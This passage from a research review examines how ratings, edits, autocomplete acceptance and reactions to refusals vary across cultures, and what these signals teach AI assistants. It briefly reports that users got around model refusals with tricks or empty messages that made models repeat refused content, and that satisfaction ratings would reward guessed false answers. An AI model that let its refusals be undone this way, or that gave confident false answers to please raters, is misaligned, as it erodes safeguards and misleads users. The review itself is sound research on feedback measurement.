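The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because noise moves some people outside the models' range. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone chose the Llama answer, which is the closest of the four to what models normally write.

### What changes when the raters change

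Several teams have trained models on different people's judgments and compared the results. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on topics such as food, manners and proverbs. Native speakers rated answers to these questions from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then trained four small models on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question, and had GPT-4o grade the models' answers to new questions against human reference answers.

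| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Average scores rose in every case, though barely for Mistral in Japanese. CARE also usually worked better than general-purpose preference data. Gemma's Chinese score fell slightly, to between 6.13 and 6.38, after training on each of three general data sets.

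The native raters may not account for the whole difference, because the general data sets also contained different questions. To isolate the raters' contribution, a researcher would have to give the same questions and answers to people from elsewhere. One of the experiments suggests that the questions matter. Guo and colleagues trained a model on Chinese raters' judgments of answers about foreign cultures, and then on an equal number of their judgments about Chinese culture. The model scored 4.69 on Chinese questions with the first set and 4.87 with the second. The corresponding scores for Arabic were 2.98 and 3.50.

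CARE also had only nine main raters, of whom two were Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese. Other native speakers rated a sample of the answers and agreed closely with the main raters (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But many of the questions had correct answers, which makes agreement easier. CARE is therefore better evidence about what models know of a culture than about how its members express satisfaction.

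For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues used a values survey instead of asking raters to judge chatbot answers. They took the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one response the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

The PLURAL researchers trained a separate version of a Llama model for each of five countries and compared each version's values with that country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of managers in 62 societies. The average error fell by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They picked the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone, 58%,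 was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected the 36 test prompts on which the two models differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

PLURAL relies on survey answers rather than on how people click or rate answers in a chat, so it inherits the survey's response styles. If respondents in one country tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, the language models will turn that agreement into preferences. Checking the result against GLOBE might not reveal this, since GLOBE also relies on questionnaires.

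The trained models also differed much less than the countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Models trained on the preferred answers alone kept 30%, so some of the loss came from the training method rather than the data.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied both the raters and the method of processing the ratings. On a five-point scale, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated how far they agreed that answers to gender-related prompts were toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

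Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. A general habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain Black participants' higher ratings for emotional awareness, because it should also have raised their toxicity ratings, and the study found no significant effect there. The regression included country, but the main results table doesn't report its effect, so the study is evidence about differences between groups within these countries, not between Germans and Americans.

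The researchers trained models on each group's ratings and had GPT-4o mini score the output. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives'.

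Ali and colleagues attribute these effects to differences in what the groups value. But the groups whose models scored lower on emotional awareness had given the original answers higher ratings for it. More generous raters may have approved more mediocre answers, which the models then learned to imitate. The effects could then reflect a difference in how the groups express their preferences. The scores also depend on GPT-4o mini's standard for emotional awareness, which may be closer to one group's idea of it than another's.

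Choices about how to process the ratings often had larger effects than the raters' demographics. The table shows how much each choice changed toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| Choice | Option | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
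| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rater only | −0.146 |
| | Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on the full set of ratings instead of a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, about twice the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's. Disagreement may contain useful information, as Ali and colleagues conclude, but some ways of handling it also left less training data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 answers, so keeping only the answers they agreed on left about 260. Comparing averaging with a majority vote is fairer because both give one label per answer, and averaging did better.

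### Whether people give the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference, which weakens the case for keeping every rating. They draw on research from the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that these people were answering without having an opinion, which he called having *non-attitudes*. Other people have *constructed preferences*, which they form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

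Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 cases, the message, the answer and the model were all identical. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello" three times, received the same friendly reply each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

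The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, when a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored it both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four more cases looked like carelessness, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question.

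These proportions describe the 44 inconsistent cases, not PRISM as a whole. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of which topics people could have opinions about. Some of the swings may have a simpler explanation, because PRISM participants usually saw an opening answer next to up to three others. A plain greeting could reasonably score low beside a charming one and high beside a broken one.

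In the other data set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests. They judged the requests in three of the pairs to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for two such requests differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The researchers judged one request in each of the other four pairs to be more harmful, and 7.9% of the ratings clearly put the two in the opposite order.

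Rewording a request in English could also shift the group average. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, although the other two pairs with equivalent wording had nearly equal averages. Translation always changes the words, so a 15-point difference between French and Hindi speakers might come from the translation.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. PluriHarms has too few similar requests to test each person this way, so they sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

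$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a}^{\text{random}}(t)\right]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme. The denominator is the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all requests.

The more consistent half of the raters judged requests more harmful than the less consistent half did, and the gap between their average harm scores is the 13.2-point shift mentioned earlier. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. To see the effect on decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. Compared with votes by the full pool, the majority changed on 17 requests when they used only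 the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 with only the less consistent half. They summarize this effect with the 18.6% figure given earlier.

The ratio may not measure inconsistency very well, though. Suppose a strict rater scores every request about fraud between 90 and 100, while a lenient one gives minor fraud 20 and serious fraud 100. The lenient rater will have a higher ratio even if each rater would repeat their own scores a week later. This could explain why lenient raters looked inconsistent. If so, a developer who removed them would be discarding people who tolerate more or make finer distinctions, and the assistant would become stricter.

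In the PluriHarms analysis, age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in raters' ratios. The largest estimated effect, for gender, was 0.044, compared with a typical ratio of about 0.87. A developer therefore couldn't identify inconsistent raters by their demographics, and removing them wouldn't greatly change the mix of these groups. But the analysis had only 97 raters and didn't include country, so it can't show whether filtering would remove more people from some cultures than from others.

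Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that better statistical models of noise could account for the inconsistency. They reply that such models treat a person without an opinion and a person swayed by wording as differing only in how noisy their answers are, although a developer should discard the first person's answer and rephrase the question for the second. They add that the errors in PluriHarms lean toward leniency and so don't cancel out, but this point is only as reliable as the ratio it is based on.

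The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because it remained among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and topic. In response to concerns about the cost of repeating questions, they say that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in commercial data, or whether filtering produces a better reward model.

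### When raters understand "helpful" differently

Consistency checks can't detect when raters understand "helpful" differently. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to someone who has just lost a job. Answer A lists the benefits they can claim, and answer B is warm but vague. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will consistently pick A, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will consistently pick B. A developer will conclude that the two raters have different preferences.

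Yet both raters might want the list of benefits if they lost their own jobs. Raters in different countries could also judge responses differently while wanting the same thing, if translators render "helpful" with a word closer to "kind" in one language and "useful" in another. Strong agreement within each country would then make the difference look more like one of values, even though it came from the translation.

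Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they reached their judgments and testing whether particular questions work differently across groups. They also recommend replacing broad words with separate questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete or clearly written. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide how much each quality should count, and cultures may disagree about that too.

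### Plural values or faulty measurement

Ali and colleagues want developers to keep disagreement among raters, because it may reflect the views of people whom a majority vote would override. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check first whether the ratings measure preferences at all. Both could be right about different ratings, and a few checks would help show which view applies to which ratings.

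| Check | Result if raters want different things | Result if the measurement is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same people judge the same answers weeks later | They disagree with one another in the same way | Each person's own ratings change |
| Researchers reword the question but keep its meaning | The disagreement stays | The disagreement changes with the wording |
| Raters describe each answer's qualities, then say which they would want for themselves | They describe the answers alike but want different ones | Most of the disagreement over "helpful" disappears |

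Real groups may show a mixture of these results. Every check could also miss a habit of politeness, because a courteous rater may be equally courteous each time and under any wording. Detecting this would require an anchor or other evidence about what the rater wants.

The public data sets allow only some of the checks. PRISM contains some repeated exchanges, but they occurred by accident and are too few to compare countries. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each person rated only five answers, which makes it hard to separate a person's rating habits from their opinion of a particular answer.

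The most promising material may be Community Alignment, the larger data set that Zhang and colleagues published alongside their survey. It has 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the choices include a written explanation. Researchers could look for sets where Brazilian and French raters chose differently and read their reasons. If both groups called the same answer warm but only one of them wanted warmth, they probably differ in values. If one group called an answer warm and the other called it insincere, the groups may want the same thing but see it in different answers.

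## Experiments on accepting and editing AI suggestions

Raters who supply preference data know they are judging answers, whereas someone who accepts an AI suggestion halfway through an email is usually just trying to finish the email. Developers can still treat the acceptance as approval and any edits as a more detailed judgment.

### How edits become training data

Suppose an assistant drafts "Send me the report by Friday" and the user changes it to "Could you send me the report by Friday?" *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from edits like this.

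| Use of the record | What the model learns | Effect of a draft the user leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text as the target | To write like the final version | The model learns to write that draft again |
| Edited text preferred to the original | That the final version beats the draft | None, because the two versions are identical |
| Amount of editing as a cost | To write drafts that need few changes | The draft gets the best possible score |

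If a user leaves a draft alone despite disliking it, the first and third methods reward the draft.

Misra and colleagues also tested how much editing habits matter. They used a language model to simulate two kinds of user who wanted exactly the same things but expressed it differently. Strong users fixed everything they disliked in a draft, and weak users fixed only part of it. The researchers trained an assistant on each kind of user's final texts, then measured how much a strong user had to edit its drafts. For summaries, the edits averaged 95% of the draft's length with no training, 54% after training on strong users' texts and 93% after training on weak users'. The last figure varied a lot between runs, but the pattern was similar when a different model played the test user. For emails, the results for the two kinds of user were much closer. If people in one culture edit less than equally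 dissatisfied people in another, their assistant may improve less.

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) developed CIPHER, a method that learns from edits without retraining the model. It handles each request in six steps.

1. CIPHER finds the most similar past requests and the preference it inferred for each, such as "bullet points, brief".
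2. A language model combines these preferences into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft that follows the description.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. CIPHER counts the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. This is the cost.
6. If the cost is within a set tolerance, CIPHER stores the description from step 2 as correct. Otherwise, a language model writes a new description that explains the edits.

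Across 200 requests, CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. But GPT-4 played the user, and it edited every draft it judged not to match its assigned preference. In a follow-up, three people edited drafts under similar instructions. Neither test included users who dislike a draft but send it anyway.

For those users, step 6 confirms the mistake. Suppose two people want politer emails and the tolerance is five tokens. If one rewrites 20 tokens and the other only adds "please", CIPHER would infer a preference for politeness from the first and record that the second liked the blunt style. A user who never edited anything would keep getting the default style, because CIPHER starts with an empty description and would confirm it every time.

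### Autocomplete in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) compared how Indians and Americans use AI writing suggestions. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a crowd-work site, and kept only people who had lived in one country all their lives. Participants wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: their favorite food, their favorite public figure, their favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

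Of these participants, 36 Indians and 29 Americans got autocomplete from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote unaided. When a writer paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, average per task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |
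| Average time per task without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Tasks in which the writer modified a suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

Indian participants accepted more suggestions even though many had little to do with India. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first public figure it suggested.

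The suggestions also made Indian and American essays more alike. The average textual similarity between an Indian and an American essay, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Indians using AI moved toward Americans' unaided style more than Americans using AI moved toward Indians', although both shifts were small. A statistical model correctly predicted the writer's country 91% of the time without AI and 84% with it. For the leave emails alone, which mention few foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who used AI mentioned family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Grammar correction doesn't explain the convergence, since the errors found by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups.

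The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat each person's four essays as the work of four different people. If each person behaved identically in all four tasks, the standard error of the 6-point gap in acceptance would be about 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 if the tasks were independent. The 11-point gap in AI text is more certain, with a standard error between 2.9 and 5.7 points.

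Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. But they calculated this by dividing a writer's overall speed, rather than the increase in speed, by the number of accepted suggestions. If two people both write 24 words a minute, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six, the second gets half the score even if AI helped both equally. The researchers limited the comparison to essays with at most seven accepted suggestions, which only partly solves this. Indians saved slightly more time per task, 99 seconds against 71, though the difference was not statistically significant.

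### What a developer would conclude from acceptance

A system that treated acceptance as approval would rate GPT-4o's suggestions as better suited to Indians than to Americans. Under Cursor's simplified reward (the acceptance rate minus 25 percentage points), the average suggestion would score 0 in India and −0.06 in the United States. The reward would therefore favor suggesting pizza and Christmas to Indians more than to Americans. If the developer then trained on the final texts, more than half of the "Indian" writing would be GPT-4o's words.

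As with thumbs-down clicks, the two groups may have different thresholds for accepting. If the suggestions' value to users is normally distributed with the same spread in both countries, the gap between 25% and 19% amounts to a fifth of a standard deviation. The suggestions may have been that much more valuable to Indians, or equally valuable to both groups if the Indian threshold was that much lower. They could also have been half a standard deviation less valuable to Indians, if the Indian threshold was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

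Rejections are also hard to interpret. Writers dismissed 69% of the rejected suggestions within half a second, mostly by continuing to type, and may not have read them. Someone who types in long bursts will reject more suggestions than someone who pauses to think, regardless of what either thinks of the wording.

### Did Indians edit more?

Agarwal and colleagues found that Indians modified the suggestions in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, and they argue from this that the suggestions suited Indians less well. To test the difference, they drew 100 random resamples of the tasks, calculated both groups' shares in each, and compared the two sets of 100 shares as if they were independent data. The result looked highly significant ($t = 6.48$), but every resample reuses the same 144 Indian and 116 American tasks. Drawing 10,000 resamples would make $t$ about ten times as large without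 adding any participants.

The spread of the resampled shares is itself an estimate of the uncertainty. It was 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans, so the standard error of the gap is about

$$\sqrt{4.2^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}$$

The 4.1-point gap in the share of tasks where participants modified suggestions is smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval runs from 8 points lower for Indians to 17 points higher, so the data don't show that Indians edited more.

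Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because people who accept more suggestions have more chances to modify one. Suppose everyone modifies 15% of the suggestions they accept. Someone who accepts five in a task has a 56% chance of modifying at least one, and someone who accepts six has a 62% chance. One extra acceptance per task would produce a larger gap than the one in the study. The share of accepted suggestions that people modify would be a better measure.

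### Why Indians might accept more

Language is an obvious possible explanation, because many Indians write English as a second language. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people wrote emails with zero, one, three or six suggestions on screen at a time. The suggestions came from GPT-2, a much older model. Emails by non-native speakers contained about 21 suggested words, compared with 14 for native speakers. But non-native speakers accepted suggestions at a clearly higher rate only when they could choose among several. Agarwal and colleagues showed one at a time, so this experiment is better evidence that language explains the larger share of AI text than that it explains the higher acceptance rate. Native and non-native speakers both modified roughly a fifth of the suggestions they accepted.

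Many participants in this experiment lived in Poland, Portugal or Italy, so language and country overlap here too. Still, the experiment shows that a gap like the one between Indians and Americans can appear without any Indian participants.

People writing in a second language may accept wording they can't judge. A participant in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) said of some parts, "there is not much I can do about it". Another counted Google results to check whether native speakers used an expression. In the experiment by Buschek and colleagues, non-native speakers were more likely to report using phrases they would not have used on their own. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), which studied Indian writers, raises the possibility that second-language writers use suggestions as reference material. If so, they may value a suggestion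 for teaching them a phrase, even if they don't like its style. The paper cautions that Indian writers may differ from second-language writers elsewhere.

People may also accept AI suggestions to save effort. Agarwal and colleagues paid each participant a fixed $2, so everyone had a reason to finish quickly. Indians who wrote unaided took longer than Americans who did, and slower writers save more time by accepting a phrase that is good enough.

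Some writers may also defer to the tool. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), one participant described suggestions as "more like a default", and another called the assistant's writing "very superior". If such attitudes are more common in some countries than in others, acceptance rates will differ even when the suggestions fit equally well.

A poor fit should make people accept fewer suggestions, so it can't explain the higher acceptance on its own. But it could make the other influences look weaker than they are. If Indians accepted more suggestions despite a worse fit, language, effort or deference must have outweighed it.

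A second experiment confirms the gap and provides some evidence on deference. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 73 Indians and 76 Americans two of the same kinds of writing task, again in English with GPT-4o autocomplete. Indians accepted 10% of suggestions and Americans 5%. The AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans'. These tests also used essays rather than people as the unit of analysis, but both gaps are large enough to remain significant after a cautious correction. The two groups modified a similar share of suggestions.

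Some participants first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions about values, such as how important religion was in its life. Among those who saw it without first answering the questions themselves, the AI's share of the text was 36% for Indians and 11% for Americans, compared with 51% and 22% among those who saw no chart. The same model supplied the suggestions, so the chart probably changed what people thought of the tool. The evidence is modest, because each condition had only about 20 people per country and two other versions of the chart had no reliable effect. But if the effect is real, acceptance measures people's attitude to the AI as well as the quality of its suggestions.

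### Writing in one's own language

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had Japanese participants write in Japanese and Americans in English, so that neither group was writing in a second language. Everyone wrote three emails to a supervisor, the first unaided. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a complete AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

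Of the Japanese participants, 96.6% requested both drafts, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. Difficulty with a foreign language can't explain this gap. Americans who requested neither draft often said they wanted to express themselves or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

Among people who requested both drafts, however, Americans kept more of the AI's text. It made up about 94% of their emails, compared with 87% to 90% of the Japanese ones. A developer who counted requests would conclude that Japanese users liked the drafts more, while one who measured editing would conclude that Americans did. The editing comparison is also skewed because it leaves out the third of Americans who were least willing to use the drafts.

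The amount of editing was also a poor indicator of whether a draft matched the writer's usual style. Without AI, Japanese participants used more apologies, polite requests and similar markers than Americans did. When given the direct draft, they used 3.7 fewer markers per 100 words than in the email they wrote unaided, but the AI's share of the text was only about 3.5 percentage points lower than with the indirect draft. Americans given the indirect draft used 4.9 more markers per 100 words than they did unaided, and the AI's share of their text was less than one percentage point lower than with the direct draft.

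These shifts largely result from how much of the drafts people kept. Anyone who leaves about 90% of a draft unchanged will end up close to its style, and their writing will shift most when that style differs most from their own. The shifts also don't prove that people disliked the result. An American might welcome a more tactful email than they would have bothered to write. Sakai and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants kept the drafts to save effort, because they trusted the AI's writing, or because they didn't notice the mismatch. Nobody sent the emails, so participants also had less reason to correct a tone that might have offended a real boss.

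## What a user's response to a refusal reveals

An assistant may decline a request because it treats the request as harmful or because it lacks a reliable answer. The user then has no draft to accept or edit. *Refusal acceptance* is how far the user goes along with the refusal. Developers have to infer it from what the user does next, and each reaction can mean several things.

| Reaction | If the user accepts the refusal | If the user doesn't |
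|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | They now want something the assistant can provide | They want the same thing and are looking for wording that works |
| Argues | They want to understand the reason | They think the refusal is a mistake |
| Changes the subject | They consider the matter closed | They have given up on the request |
| Thanks the assistant | They appreciate the explanation | They are being polite |
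| Leaves | They need nothing more | They have given up or gone to another tool |

Someone who stops asking after a refusal may agree with it. They may also be deferring to the assistant because they assume it knows better, or have given up because they expect another try to fail. Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret because it fits all three explanations, and people also go silent after answers they like.

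### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 language models to estimate how often refusals drive people away. The method relies on the randomness in how models write, which means that the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Kireyev compared near-identical requests with different outcomes to estimate

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

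Here $T = 1$ marks conversations in which the model's first response was a refusal. $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user writes again after a refusal and 0 if not. $Y(0)$ is 1 if the user would have written again after an answer and 0 if not. The result is the average change in the chance of another message when the model refuses instead of answering, among people whose requests it refused.

For 13 combinations of model and data set, Kireyev could precisely measure how a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Refusals lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. Simply comparing refused and answered requests would have been misleading, because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, adjusting for this shrank the gap from 21 points to 3.

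Most users who go silent after a refusal would have done so anyway. Kireyev's figures for one version of GPT-4 Turbo imply that about 79% of refused users did not write again, and that about 69% would not have done so even if the model had answered.

The users who stayed had rarely accepted the refusal. When Kireyev had a language model classify their next messages, 58% of the non-empty ones retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% used tricks to get around restrictions. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message makes the model respond again, and the new response often contained what the model had just refused to produce. A developer who counts any further message as engagement would count all of these as successes.

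The analysis covered only conversations that began in English, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers. Kireyev had to assume that the text of a request and its risk score captured everything that affected both the refusal and the user's reaction. Even with the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal made users more likely to leave by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample of risky requests. Two countries could therefore differ in how often users leave just because their users ask for different things.

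Logs also don't show what users do after they leave. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked for shopping or travel advice. Only 18 contained a relevant follow-up, and none of the 67 showed an eventual purchase. People followed up in 35% of the English conversations and 15% of those in other languages. According to the paper, this difference shouldn't be treated as an effect of language, since the topics, dates and assistants also differed.

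### Why people may prefer a false answer

Experiments can ask people directly how they feel about a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the answers.

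Users rated false answers 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, so they often noticed that something was wrong. They were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was 3.38 and true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, so false answers scored roughly 3.0. Refusals without an explanation scored just over 1.2.

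When there were two refusals, adding a short reason, such as that the assistant had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

Training a model on these satisfaction ratings would teach it to guess. But the participants hadn't asked the questions themselves, and a false answer had no consequences for them. The survey also asked how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", so some may have given a refusal the lowest rating because it contained no answer, even if they thought refusing was right.

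After all 18 questions, however, people who had seen refusals rated the assistant overall about as highly as people who hadn't. The exception was people with a strong *need for cognitive closure*, a dislike of uncertainty and open questions, who rated an assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than one that sometimes did. If this trait is more common in some countries, users there may value refusals less, which would be a difference in values. The study could not test this because all participants lived in the United States and nearly all were native English speakers. It also used prewritten responses, so participants could not argue, rephrase or switch to another tool.

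### How wording changes the reaction

Reactions also depend on how an assistant refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants in the United States each rate eight responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful. The researchers gave participants a motive for each request. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The response was one of five kinds:

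- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- *partial compliance*, which gave general information without any usable detail and never mentioned refusing
- a full answer

People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were assigned. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But the six reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing.

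Partial compliance may be popular partly because people don't notice the refusal. A user who doesn't recognize a vague answer as a refusal might ask for more detail or leave content, but in neither case have they rejected or accepted the refusal.

In the same study, participants' views of what was ethically appropriate depended on the response they had seen, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. A user who accepts a refusal may therefore have deferred to the assistant and adopted its standard, rather than already agreed with it. Zheng and colleagues note that perceptions may differ between cultures, but they didn't test this.

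*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptance of a refusal as a matter of degree. Qin and colleagues interviewed 22 creative writers while a chatbot refused ordinary requests, such as writing an outline or improving a paragraph. The refusals varied in tone and suggested other activities, such as visiting a café to observe people. The researchers defined acceptance as willingness to reflect on when to use AI, rather than ignoring the refusal or getting around it with another system.

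A writer who closes the chat and goes to the café would leave the same record as one who closes it and opens another chatbot, though under this definition only the first has accepted the refusal.

The writers also interpreted the same kind of refusal differently. When the chatbot explained why it was inappropriate to ask AI for help, one writer who saw the chatbot as just a tool felt scolded, while another found the explanation "caring". Some welcomed refusals only at certain stages of their work, and one wanted them throughout any creative process. Qin and colleagues report the participants' ages, genders and writing experience but not their nationalities, and they did not compare cultures.

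### How people refuse one another

In the best-known study of refusals across cultures, published in 1990, Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz found that, compared with Americans, Japanese speakers apologized more when they refused someone of higher status and less when they refused someone of lower status. They did so in English as well as in Japanese, so habits from a first language can survive a switch to a second one. Researchers later gave written scenarios to 53 Chinese and Japanese speakers and found that the two groups used similar kinds of phrases about equally often, but in a different order.

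Sadler and Eröz, drawing on the 1990 study, explain that people usually refuse with some indirectness and often negotiate the refusal over several turns. A user who expects such a negotiation may ask again as an ordinary next step, not out of anger. But these studies recorded how people refuse, while a developer needs to know how people react to being refused. A person who refuses others indirectly might find a blunt refusal offensive, or might accept it at once because it leaves nothing to negotiate.

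AI refusals also differ from most human ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the linguists' categories to code the responses of 16 models to 200 harmful requests. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and 70% gave an ethical reason, often one that criticized the request. People often give an explanation before they refuse, but only 3% of the AI refusals followed that order. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026.

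Li and colleagues didn't measure how users reacted. But if apologies matter more to users in one country than in another, removing them could widen the gap in complaints between the two countries, even if users in both agree about which requests an assistant should refuse. If the logs being compared come from different years, a change in the models could also look like a difference between the users.

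### When a first no is not meant literally

In some settings, people know that a first refusal is a formality. *Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers they want and make offers they don't expect others to accept. An Iranian taxi driver may say the ride is free but expect the passenger to insist on paying.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) used 450 role-play scenarios to test whether language models could follow these conventions. Persian norms called for taarof in 70% of them. In the rest, a ritual refusal would be out of place, such as when an employee brings a traditional drink for everyone. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behavior, and its judgments matched human judgments in 94% of a sample. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people.

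| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

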